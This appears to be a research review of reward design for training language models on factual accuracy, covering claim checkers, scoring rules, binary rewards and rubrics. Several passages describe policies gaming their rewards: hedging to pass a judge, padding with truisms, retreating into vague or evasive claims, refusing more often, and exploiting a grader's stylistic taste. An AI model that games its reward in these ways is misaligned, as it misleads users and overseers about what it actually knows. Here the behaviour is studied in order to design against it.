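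The choice of rule matters most for claims that no search can settle, such as Marie Curie's walk through the Luxembourg Gardens. If undetermined claims count as harmless, the policy can raise its score by inventing such details. If the reward leaves them out, inventing them doesn't change the score. Counting them as false discourages the policy from inventing details, but also from stating true facts that are poorly documented. In the example, even the century has only a 60% chance of passing, so a policy whose other claims pass more often would score higher by not mentioning the composer's birth.

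### Claims with two readings

An ambiguous claim, unlike a vague one, is true on one reading and false on another. Suppose a drug halved deaths from heart disease in a trial but left the total number of deaths unchanged. "The drug halved deaths in the trial" is true if "deaths" means deaths from heart disease and false if it means all deaths. A verifier that finds a report of the halving may well mark the claim as supported, although many readers will think it means all deaths. None of the three rules helps, because the verdict isn't "undetermined".

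If an ambiguous claim has two readings, each with an independent 50% chance of being true, a verifier that accepts the claim when either reading is true will pass it 75% of the time. The policy therefore earns more reward from ambiguous wording than from a clear claim with a 50% chance of being true. A verifier that requires both readings to be true will pass the ambiguous claim only 25% of the time, which removes the incentive but also penalizes unintentional ambiguity.

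A better standard is to judge a claim by the reading the user would naturally take. The verifier needs the prompt and the whole answer to do this, and OpenAI's claim grader gets both. A verifier that gets only a rewritten claim may miss the ambiguity, because the extractor may already have picked a reading. These points are inferred from how the checkers work, not from measurements of trained policies.

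### Does training make answers vaguer?

The clearest human ratings come from supervised training, not reinforcement learning. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) had models write texts and split them into claims, then used a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to predict which claims were true. Another model merged the claims predicted to be true into new texts, which were used to train the original model. In Mistral-7B's biographies, the share of supported claims rose from 29.6% to 76.6%, but the average answer shrank from 63 claims to about 10 and refusals rose from 1% to 29%.

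Two annotators then rated the detail in 100 of the trained model's biographies, ignoring accuracy. A score of 0 meant a refusal or nothing beyond trivial information, 1 meant a vague or clumsy answer that left obvious gaps, and 2 meant a solid answer with many details. The average was 0.95, or 1.145 without the 17 refusals. One biography that scored 0 consisted of the sentence "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence." One that scored 1 said that Max Schreck began his career in the theater and moved to film.

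The paper describes the untrained model's biographies as always quite detailed, but it reports no ratings for them, so the size of the change is unknown. It does offer a plausible mechanism, which is that selecting the claims a model is surest of tends to select the vague ones. Where the internal classifier and a check against Wikipedia disagreed, the claims that only the classifier accepted were shorter. In Mistral's biographies they averaged 5.8 words, against 7.0 for those that only the Wikipedia check accepted. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, only the classifier accepted "Raumer published books", while only the Wikipedia check accepted that he became a professor at the University of Halle.

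A checker can also discourage vague claims. In the same paper, the verifier rejected some claims that the documents supported, and these tended to be vague or to need extra reasoning.

There is little evidence from reinforcement learning. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, penalizes policies that game the judge with hedges such as "red or orange". Each hedge beyond a set allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra hedges cut it by 39%. The penalty suggests that its designers took hedging seriously, but its description doesn't include how often the models hedged with or without it. Amatya and colleagues concluded that the published rewards they compared credit length, format or brevity, none of which measures how specific a claim is.

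Claim counts also can't show whether training makes answers vaguer, because "born in 1843" and "born on 12 March 1843" can each count as one claim. A direct test would be to ask a policy about the same facts before and after training on a claim reward, and record how often a full date becomes just a year or a name becomes "a colleague".

### Evasion or honest reporting

A vague answer is sometimes the most accurate one a model can give. If a model answers 1843, 1846 and 1849 on different attempts, "the 1840s" reflects what it has learned, and an exact date would imply knowledge it doesn't have. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* similarly argues that a vague biography at least gives the reader some information, unlike a refusal.

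Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, describe vague claims more generally as partial refusals. A claim rules out some of the ways the world could be. An exact date rules out more than a century does, and a refusal rules out none. They prefer vague claims to words like "likely" because readers can't tell what probability such words stand for. Even "I think there is an 80% chance" describes how sure the model is, which may differ from how often it is right.

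The objection is that the same wording can withhold information the model could have given. In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) give the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in the United States, although it can also name the hospital in Honolulu. They suggest this happens because "Barack Obama" and "United States" appear together so often in training text. The answer is true but does not deserve credit for caution.

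The same vague sentence can be honest from one model and evasive from another, depending on whether the model could have given the exact answer correctly. To test this, one can ask the model for the exact answer many times. If the replies are scattered, the vague wording was honest, and if nearly all of them give the same correct answer, it was evasive. The vague claim is marked "supported" in both cases, so a reward based only on verdicts can't teach a policy the difference.

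### Paying for specificity

One remedy gives a specific claim more credit than a vague one. Cohen and colleagues arrange the correct answers to each question in levels, with the most informative at level 1. A correct answer at level *j* earns 1/√*j*, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −1.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, use a similar score for editing finished answers. A supported claim earns 1 in its original form and 0.6 in a less specific form, a deleted claim earns 0, and an unsupported claim costs 1. If the exact claim has probability *p* of being supported and the coarser one has probability *q*, their expected scores are 2*p* − 1 and 1.6*q* − 1. The exact claim is therefore the better choice when

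*p* > 0.8*q*

The table shows both scores for the composer's birth date, assuming that a search can settle every claim. The date, decade and century are levels 1, 2 and 3.

| Wording | Unsure model: chance of being right | Huang and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues | Surer model: chance of being right | Huang and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact date | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
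| Decade | 80% | 0.28 | 0.37 | 95% | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Century | about 100% | 0.60 | 0.58 | about 100% | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The unsure model still does best with the century, but the surer one now does best with the exact date, which could never happen if the reward depended only on verdicts. The decade is not the best choice for either model. Many readers would prefer a decade that is 80% certain to a century, but the reward would need different numbers to favor it. Huang and colleagues' score gives the decade and the century the same value, since any coarser version is worth 0.6.

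A policy can learn to be more specific and more accurate at once if it is rewarded for both, as Cohen and colleagues found when they trained small models on short factual questions. On a set of questions with answers at several levels of detail, PPO training raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's informativeness score from 37.5 to 52.4 and its accuracy from 45.1% to 52.1%. Prompting the model to be informative, without this training, raised its informativeness score only to 39.1. They trained the larger models with DPO on the same scores, and the 8-billion-parameter model's informativeness score rose from 53.4 to 64.2.

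The training also made the models decline more questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 28.9% to 61.7%, but the share of all questions it got right fell from 28.9% to 21.5%. In a sample of 200 wrong answers, 13% were much longer than the original model's, and the researchers suspect the model had learned to pad its answers, treating length as information. The method also needs a ranked list of correct answers for every question, which would be hard to prepare for an open-ended biography.

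Huang and colleagues tested their editor on 2,280 LongFact prompts. For each claim in a draft by GPT-5.4, the editor proposed one coarser version, estimated the support for both, and then kept the original, used the coarser version or deleted the claim. Its cut-offs were set on separate data to limit the share of unsupported claims. The share of supported claims rose from 92.3% to 98.7%, and the answers kept 94% of their specificity by the researchers' measure. The average score per claim rose from 0.846 to 0.913. An editor that could only delete claims reached 0.902, so most of the gain did not depend on vaguer wording. Refusing whole answers scored only 0.607.

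Jiang and colleagues set a target for accuracy instead of penalizing vagueness. Their method draws 100 answers to a question from the model and groups those that mean the same thing. It starts with the most common answer and adds the closest alternatives one by one. If the most common answer for the year of Brexit is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often. Another model then writes a claim that covers the chosen answers and excludes the others. The researchers use a separate set of questions with known answers to work out how far to expand the set of chosen answers so that the claims reach the target accuracy with high probability. On the test questions, accuracy met the target and stayed close to it, so the claims were not much vaguer than necessary.

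They also used the results to train a model that rewrites claims to a requested level of confidence. Given the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994, the model kept the full date when asked for a guess and gave only the year when asked to be somewhat confident. When asked to be confident, it wrote that Díaz was born on a day that is "not a typical or common birthdate". An accuracy target alone can't prevent claims like this, which are unlikely to be wrong because they contain almost no information.

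In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) let the user choose what share of an answer's facts must be right. They made training examples by deleting the facts to which a model assigned the lowest confidence until the rest met the target, then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the examples. The table shows how often biographies of 183 people met each target.

| Target share of correct facts | Ordinary prompt | Target stated in the prompt | After training |
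|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 23.6% |

Stating a target did not help until the model had trained on such requests, and even then it missed each target more than three-quarters of the time. The method removes doubtful facts rather than making them less specific. But it measures informativeness by counting facts, so this measure would not show whether the remaining facts had become vaguer.

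### Attaching a confidence to each claim

A policy can also keep the exact date and state its confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes a correctness reward as standard for reasoning models. That reward gives the policy no reason to state its confidence honestly, because a correct claim gets the same reward at 50% confidence as at 99%. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives the best expected score when the stated confidence equals the true probability.

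*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses the logarithmic rule. If the policy states a confidence *q*, it gets ln *q* when the claim is right and ln(1 − *q*) when it is wrong. For a claim with a true probability *p*, the expected reward is

*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)

The slope of this expression with respect to *q* is *p*/*q* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*), which is zero only when *q* = *p*. The second derivative is negative everywhere, so that point is the maximum. If the composer's exact date has a 50% chance of being right, the average reward falls from −0.69 when the model states 50% confidence to −0.78 at 70% and −1.20 at 90%.

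The policy still chooses which claim to make. If it reports its confidence honestly, the exact date earns −0.69, the decade −0.50 and the century about 0, so the vaguest claim still earns the most. The policy also earns 0 if it makes no claim, or if it makes a claim that is certainly false, such as that the composer was born in 1200, and gives it a confidence of 0%.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) works out conditions that exclude this last trick. One of them is that the best expected reward must rise with the chance of being right. A simple formula that meets it gives one point for a correct claim and subtracts the Brier score, the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). With an honest confidence, the expected reward is

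*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*²

A claim that is certainly false now earns 0 and one that is certainly true earns 1. But the exact date earns 0.25, the decade 0.64 and the century 1, so the policy still has every reason to be vague. Multiplying these rewards by Cohen and colleagues' weights for specificity would help, and would not change which confidence is best. The century would still win for the unsure model, but for the surer one the exact date would earn 0.81, the decade 0.64 and the century 0.58. (This is a calculation, not an experimental result.)

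The scores also depend on the verifier's verdicts rather than on whether the claims are true. In the first example, the verifier supports only 30 of the 100 exact dates, although 50 are right. If undetermined claims count as false, the best-scoring confidence for those dates is therefore 30%. When Liu and Wang prepared training data for their system, CURE, they instead aimed for a confidence of about 0.5 on claims that the search left undetermined, above 0.8 on supported claims and near 0 on unsupported ones.

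For long answers, *LoVeC* (2025) applies a logarithmic score to every statement and adds smaller rewards for informativeness and format to preserve the quality of the text. Liu and Wang first tried to reward accuracy and honest confidence together by adding a Brier term to their claim reward. About 95% of the policy's confidences ended up above 0.9, whether or not the claims were right. As the policy improved, most of its claims were correct, so it could easily score well by giving them all high confidence. Comparisons between answers were also too noisy, because the answers differed far more in their claims than in how well their confidences matched the facts.

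They then trained the model's claims and confidence scores separately. They first used DPO to teach confidence, on pairs of outputs that made the same claims but where the preferred output had corrected scores. They then used GRPO to improve only the claims. At inference, the system can drop claims below a chosen confidence and show the score beside each remaining claim.

On LongFact, CURE's claims were 90.2% accurate, compared with 79.4% for the model trained with Chen and colleagues' claim reward and 74.5% for the starting model. On biographies, the figures were 65.9%, 47.1% and 45.7%. The comparison somewhat favors CURE, because VeriScore extracted the other models' claims while CURE listed its own, and the claim-reward results came from the earlier paper.

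The confidence scores improved less. AUROC, a standard measure, is the chance that a correct claim has a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. CURE raised AUROC from 0.591 to 0.669 on LongFact, but on biographies it fell slightly, from 0.691 to 0.676. Readers who trust the printed scores will therefore still be misled fairly often.

In *Only Say What You Know*, the model judges reliability in its reasoning, and the reader sees only the answer. GPT-5 rewrote the training answers, softening some doubtful content and removing the rest. This raised factual precision from 67.8% to 79.8% in a sample of 1,000, and 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing new. The trained models use their reliability labels, since their answers became longer when the researchers switched "unreliable" labels to "reliable" and shorter when they did the opposite.

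Training Llama-3.1-8B to write only the reliable parts of an answer raised its average VeriScore F1 by about 10 points, while training it to refuse whole questions cut the score from 61.5 to 24.2. But the final answers of three Qwen3 models became 56% to 63% shorter, and F1 doesn't measure how much of the remaining text is vaguer or more hedged than before.

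## All-or-nothing rewards and checks of the whole answer

Checking claims one at a time is slow, and a reward based on the share of supported claims encourages padding. A simpler design has one model read the whole answer alongside evidence, then gives the answer a reward of 1 if the model finds no error and 0 otherwise.

### One verdict for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) call this design a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR, in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They are a different group from Chen and colleagues at Meta, and they compare Binary RAR with the Meta group's kind of claim reward. Before training, they saved up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, a keyword search picks the eight passages from those pages that best match an answer. Qwen3-32B, an open model, then reads the prompt, answer and passages in a single call.

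The verifier gives 0 only if the answer clearly contradicts the passages. It doesn't penalize omissions, or claims that the passages don't mention. The paragraph about Marie Curie would get 0 because it gives the wrong year for the chemistry prize. With the year corrected, it would get 1, even though no source confirms the walk through the Luxembourg Gardens.

Binary RAR's verifier read about 4,000 tokens of evidence per answer. The researchers' version of the claim reward fetched four shorter passages for every claim, or about 31,000 tokens for a biography with 30 claims. Binary RAR processed answers two to four times as fast as the claim reward.

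The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to general instructions, corrected for length.

| Training | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| DPO on claim scores | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| GRPO, overall quality judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
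| GRPO, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

For long answers, Binary RAR leads the VeriScore reward by only about 3 points, which is a small gap given that Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of evidence or judge can move scores more than any training method they tested. The two differ more in general quality. The VeriScore model lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval, even though the researchers stopped its training after 1,000 steps instead of the usual 2,000 to limit such damage. With Qwen3-4B, the VeriScore model lost only 3.3 points on AlpacaEval but had a higher share of wrong claims than the Binary RAR model, 46.9% against 37.7%.

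Binary RAR made the 8-billion-parameter model's biographies much shorter, cutting the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short questions, "I don't know" earns the same reward as a correct answer. After training, the model declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of factual questions about people and things of varying fame. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When told to guess, it got 20.6% of all the questions right, about the same as before training, so it had not forgotten the answers.

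### Splitting or partial credit?

Unlike the VeriScore reward, binary RAR doesn't split the answer into claims, gives no partial credit, and lets undetermined claims pass. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested three rewards that fall between the two.

| Reward | Splits the answer? | Score | Undetermined claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | Yes | Share of supported claims | Fail | Lower AlpacaEval score |
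| VeriScore with a cut-off | Yes | 1 if the share passes one half, otherwise 0 | Fail | Still sensitive to style, lower general quality |
| Share not contradicted | Yes | 0 to 1 | Pass | More correct but less relevant statements |
| Whole-answer rating | No | 0 to 10 | Pass | Policy exploited the verifier's taste in style |
| Binary RAR | No | 0 or 1 | Pass | General quality nearly unchanged |

The last two rewards differ only in their scale, so a 0-or-1 score seems to help when the verifier reads the whole answer. However, the verifier's instructions define the 0-to-10 rating as confidence that the answer contains no error, not as a measure of how much of the answer is correct. A more polished answer might raise the rating from 7 to 9 with no change in the facts. GRPO would then reinforce the polish, whereas a 0-or-1 score hides such small differences.

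VeriScore with a cut-off of one half is a poor test of all-or-nothing scoring, because an answer with six supported claims out of ten gets the full reward. Once the policy's answers reliably pass the cut-off, fixing the remaining errors doesn't raise the reward. The experiments also leave out the most informative combination, which would split the answer into claims and give a reward of 1 only if every claim passes.

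### Splitting without partial credit

Wang and colleagues used nearly that combination in their December 2025 study, where the main part of the reward was 1 only if every claim had support. They prompted one model to label each sentence of the answer against a reference text in a single call, which shows that a checker can split an answer without a separate call for every part. Their check is much stricter than Binary RAR, since any factual sentence without a clear supporting passage fails.

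With this reward, the share of Qwen3-4B's LongFact answers in which every claim was correct rose from 38% to 73%, but the answers became shorter, as described earlier.

Wang and colleagues also tested a version that still split answers into claims but replaced the 0-or-1 score with the share of claims that were supported. Partial credit gave slightly better accuracy per claim, but only a limited advantage in the number of fully correct answers. Of the available tests, this one best isolates partial credit, and the effect on factuality was small. The comparison did not cover general quality, where Binary RAR had its clearest advantage.

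*From Refuse to Richness*, a 2026 paper with the same lead author, measured more of the side effects. It compared an all-or-nothing reward for supported sentences with a mixed reward, which gives a weight of 0.5 to the same all-or-nothing verdict, 0.4 to coverage of a list of key points, and 0.1 to winning a judge's comparison. The second model in the table is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

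| Model and reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage score | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, all-or-nothing | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Llama, before training | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 | 4.6% |
| Llama, all-or-nothing | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 | 1.6% |
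| Llama, mixed | 38.2% | 0.461 | 17.8 | 5.8% |

The all-or-nothing reward roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but both models covered fewer of the key points and became worse at creative writing, which the reward was not meant to affect. Under the mixed reward, an answer with one unsupported sentence can still earn half the total reward. This preserved coverage, but the share of fully supported answers rose much less.

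### Why all-or-nothing rewards favor short answers

Suppose each claim in an answer has an independent 95% chance of passing the check. The chance that all the claims in a ten-claim answer pass is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Claims in the answer | Chance that all pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |
| 30 | 21% |

Under an all-or-nothing reward, adding a claim with probability *p* of passing multiplies the expected reward by *p*. A claim must be certain to pass just to break even, whereas under *F*/(*T* + 1) its probability of passing only had to match the answer's current reward. Adding a claim that might fail lowers the expected reward, and deleting one raises it. Truisms earn no extra credit and can't make up for an error elsewhere, so the model has no incentive to pad its answer, but it does have an incentive to say less.

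The strength of that incentive depends on how the reward treats undetermined claims. Suppose 90% of the policy's claims are true, but the evidence can settle only half of the true claims and half of the false ones. If only contradictions count as errors, each claim has a 95% chance of passing. If every claim needs support, the chance is 45%, and a ten-claim answer passes about once in 3,000 attempts. Binary RAR therefore puts much less pressure on the policy to shorten its answers than Wang and colleagues' reward does. But it also doesn't penalize the policy for inventing details that the passages don't mention.

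Long answers also make it harder for the policy to learn. If each of 30 claims has a 90% chance of passing, only 4% of answers pass. All the answers in a group of eight then have a 71% chance of failing together, which leaves GRPO with no difference in reward to learn from. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check facts, makes the same argument for any output with several required parts. In *From Refuse to Richness*, the share of fully supported biographies written without reference documents stayed near zero whichever reward the researchers used.

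### What the KL penalty does

A policy can get a perfect all-or-nothing score by always writing "I don't know." Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, explains how the KL penalty changes this. Without the penalty, every policy whose answers always pass is equally good, including one that repeats a single safe sentence. With the penalty, the best possible policy gives each answer *y* a probability proportional to

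*a*(*y*) × *e*^(*r*(*y*)/*β*)

Here *a*(*y*) is the answer's probability under the starting model, *r*(*y*) is its reward of 0 or 1, and *β* is the strength of the penalty. The formula multiplies every passing answer's probability by the same factor, so a passing answer that was twice as likely as another remains twice as likely. As *β* gets smaller, the ideal policy approaches the starting model with its failing answers filtered out.

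Even this ideal policy writes shorter answers. Suppose the starting model writes ten-claim answers half the time and 30-claim answers the other half, and each claim has a 95% chance of passing. About 74% of the answers that survive filtering have ten claims. But the policy doesn't write one-line replies, because the starting model didn't write any. Dymetman argues that real networks usually can't match the filtered model exactly, and that a very weak penalty then pushes them toward a small number of safe answers.

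Chen, Asai and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the penalty. With a coefficient of 0.001, the policy wrote very short, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. A coefficient of 0.003 prevented this. Their main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without a similar drop in win rate, while the run with Qwen3-4B used 0.003, so the right coefficient may depend on the model.

Wang and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, which may be one reason their answers lost so much correct information. But the two studies are hard to compare, because that loss occurred mainly on LongFact and on questions about supplied documents, while claim counts for Binary RAR are reported only for biographies.

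### Checking only the most suspicious claims

An answer is fully correct exactly when its worst claim is correct, so a checker that could always find the worst claim would not need to check the others. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, the *critic*, to look for that claim. The critic picks a sentence from the answer and briefly states a claim in it that may be false. An automatic check confirms that the sentence makes that claim, which stops the critic from inventing errors. FActScore's verifier then checks the claim against Wikipedia. The critic gets the reward if the claim is false, and the policy gets it otherwise.

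Training made the critic better at choosing which claims to dispute. Given a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud, the untrained critic disputed that Wadud was a prominent scholar based in the United States. The trained critic instead disputed the false claim that Wadud had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, when the prayer had taken place in a church hall.

In the experiments, the critic proposed four claims for each biography, while an eight-sentence biography contained about 30. The table shows Qwen3-8B results for this method and for DPO training that checked every claim.

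| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | FActScore | Verifier calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| Every claim checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Critic's choices checked | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic cut the number of verifier calls by a factor of 5.7 without lowering accuracy. Over three runs with Qwen3-4B, RLAC averaged 83.1% and checking every claim averaged 79.3%, with standard deviations below 2 points. On medical topics, the scores were 95.5% and 94.5%. The call counts exclude the compute used to run and train the critic, which is as large as the policy. The prompts also asked for exactly four or eight sentences, so the policy had less room to avoid errors by writing less.

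The critic has to keep learning. When the researchers froze it, Qwen3-4B reached a slightly higher FActScore than with a trained critic (82.5% against 81.7%), but the number of correct claims in its biographies fell from 19.6 before training to 17.8. With a trained critic, the number rose to 21.6. When the researchers replaced the verifier's verdicts with random ones, the policy ended up slightly less accurate than it started.

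RLAC is perhaps more useful where nobody can list everything to check. In programming tasks, the critic proposes an input that might make the code fail. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on 2,000 problems averaged 53.2% on a set of coding tests, up from 50.8%. Training with prepared test cases for about 22,000 problems gave an average of 52.3%.

### What splitting adds

Overlapping claims can make a split reward noisier. In an example from Wu, Zhang and colleagues, an extractor turns one sentence calling Aaron Kwok a renowned Hong Kong singer and actor into six overlapping claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) tries to improve the splitting by rewarding the extractor when its claims lead the verifier to the right verdict on the original sentence.

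*Only Say What You Know*, the only outside comparison of Binary RAR with a VeriScore-based reward, trained five models with each and found almost no difference in VeriScore's F1.

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.8 | 59.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

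Scores with the two rewards never differed by more than 0.7 points. Neither reward came close to reproducing the large drop in hallucinations from the original Binary RAR experiment. Qwen3-8B's precision rose only from 60.2% to 62.7% with Binary RAR, and Llama-3.1-8B's stayed at about 63% with either reward. Llama's F1 rose because it made more supported claims. These scores don't measure general quality, so they don't show whether Binary RAR's advantage on AlpacaEval would hold up.

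Splitting answers into claims therefore doesn't seem necessary for rewarding factual accuracy, and checking the whole answer takes less compute. The case for splitting is stronger when nearly every answer contains an error, since the policy then needs partial credit to learn anything, or when training has to assign credit to particular sentences. Splitting is also useful for measurement, and Chen, Asai and colleagues used it to calculate their hallucination rates. But none of these experiments varied the splitting while keeping the evidence, the treatment of undetermined claims and the scoring rule the same.

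## How rubric rewards work and what they gain

A claim checker can judge only what the policy wrote. A rubric's criteria are usually written before the answer, so an answer loses points for what it omits. The number of points available is also the same for every answer to a prompt, unlike the denominator of *F*/*T*. Adding a true fact that meets no criterion therefore earns nothing, and deleting the hardest part of an answer loses the points for that part.

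### One prompt and five criteria

Gunjal and colleagues publish the rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The question includes his weight and blood results. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit for amounts of dissolved salts), but the reference answer is to start with only about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast can do harm.

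The table applies five of the rubric's seven criteria to two invented answers. Answer A uses the formula, notes that the acidosis is severe and advises giving all 780 mEq. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of correcting the acidosis faster, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | Met | Not met |
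| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the first correction should be partial | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Says that the blood results show severe acidosis | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Fails to mention the risk of correcting too fast | −1 | Met | Not met |

The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights (16 here). Answer A gets (5 + 2 − 1)/16, or 0.38, and answer B gets (5 + 4)/16, or 0.56, so training pushes the policy toward B.

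Papers handle negative criteria in different ways. If the denominator included the −1, a perfect answer would score 16/15, more than 1. Gunjal and colleagues avoided this in their experiments by rewording each negative criterion as a fault to avoid and giving it a positive weight. HealthBench keeps negative points, so a bad enough answer scores below zero.

Answer A still earns more than a third of the marks for advice that could harm the patient. Under Gunjal and colleagues' instructions for writing rubrics, an answer that misses an essential item is invalid, but in a weighted sum it loses only that item's 5 points. The two criteria left out of the table, worth 3 points each, reward setting out the calculation and using the patient's figures. If a lenient grader gave A both, it would score 12/22 (0.55) and overtake B, at 9/22 (0.41).

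The rubric also encourages guessing, because a wrong answer loses few points or none. Suppose the policy has a probability *p* of naming the right dose. A correct dose earns 5 points, and a wrong one loses none unless a negative criterion covers it. Gunjal and colleagues' instructions allow a penalty of at most 2 points, and even with that penalty, guessing raises the expected score when 5*p* > 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 29%. With the weights they used in training, 1.0 for an essential item and 0.9 for a fault, the threshold is about 47%. A false statement that no criterion anticipates loses no points, which helps explain why Baichuan added a claim checker to its rubric. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) similarly notes that if the rubric lacks an important requirement, the reward can mislead even when the judge's feedback reads well.

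### Where the criteria come from

Having physicians write criteria, as HealthBench did, is expensive. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to use less expert time at the investment company Vanguard, where researchers trained a model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria that a judge could apply to any query. They combined the rubric score with a measure of whether the search found the right passages. With this reward, 44% of GRPO groups contained answers with different scores, compared with 6.5% for a simple hit-or-miss reward. The rubric doesn't account for all of that increase, because the search measure also gave partial credit.

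Most projects have a language model write the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o or o3-mini write each rubric from a question and a reference answer. They did this for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, and the rubrics averaged 7.5 items.

Other methods look for criteria in the differences between answers. *MatrixReward* (2026) shows a model four answers in order of quality and asks for three to five criteria that would also suit other valid answers. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses GRPO to train the model that writes the rubrics. The main reward depends on whether a rubric scores the report people preferred above the one they rejected.

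A model can also research the question before writing the rubric, as in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The paper reports competitive results from only 1,000 to 3,000 training examples. In one version, the model being trained wrote its own rubrics, and these rubrics gave their best overall results in the third round.

Instructions to rubric writers are fairly consistent across papers. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) rules out vague words such as "good" and requires each item to have a clear pass or fail. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) calls for criteria that overlap little, so that an answer does not lose points twice for one mistake. The bicarbonate rubric breaks that rule, because an answer that never mentions the danger of a fast correction will probably lose the 4 points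 for explaining the partial dose and another point for the omission.

In several experiments, criteria written for the individual prompt worked better than more general ones. Gunjal and colleagues found that four generic criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, worked worse than prompt-specific ones. In *RubricRAG* (2026), human-written rubrics for a specific question also told good answers from bad ones better than coarser human-written rubrics did.

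### Who adds up the verdicts

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum in the example *explicit aggregation*. A judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the whole rubric along with the answer and gives one score from 1 to 10.

They tested both on Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Implicit aggregation gave the strongest results overall. Compared with rewards from a judge that had no rubric, the best rubric reward gave relative increases of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The smaller gain is in some ways more convincing, because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench answers, so some of the HealthBench gain could reflect its grading biases.

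This is evidence against one particular weighted sum, not necessarily against judging items separately. The explicit version allowed only "met" or "not met" and used four weights that the researchers set by hand. The implicit judge could give intermediate marks and set its own weight for each item. For answer A above, it could give 2 out of 10 because the dose is dangerous, however good the arithmetic. But nobody can then see which criterion lowered the score.

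A judge can also read all the rubric items at once and still return a verdict for each. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, trained an 8-billion-parameter verifier to do this. A formula then gives explicit requirements twice the weight of general principles. Training raised the verifier's accuracy on individual criteria from 86.3% to 93.2%.

In their comparison of judges with and without a checklist, described earlier, Gunjal and colleagues also tested physician-written rubrics and a reference answer on its own. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, using implicit aggregation for every rubric, and tested on 1,000 others.

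| What the judge saw, besides the prompt and answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference | 35.9% |

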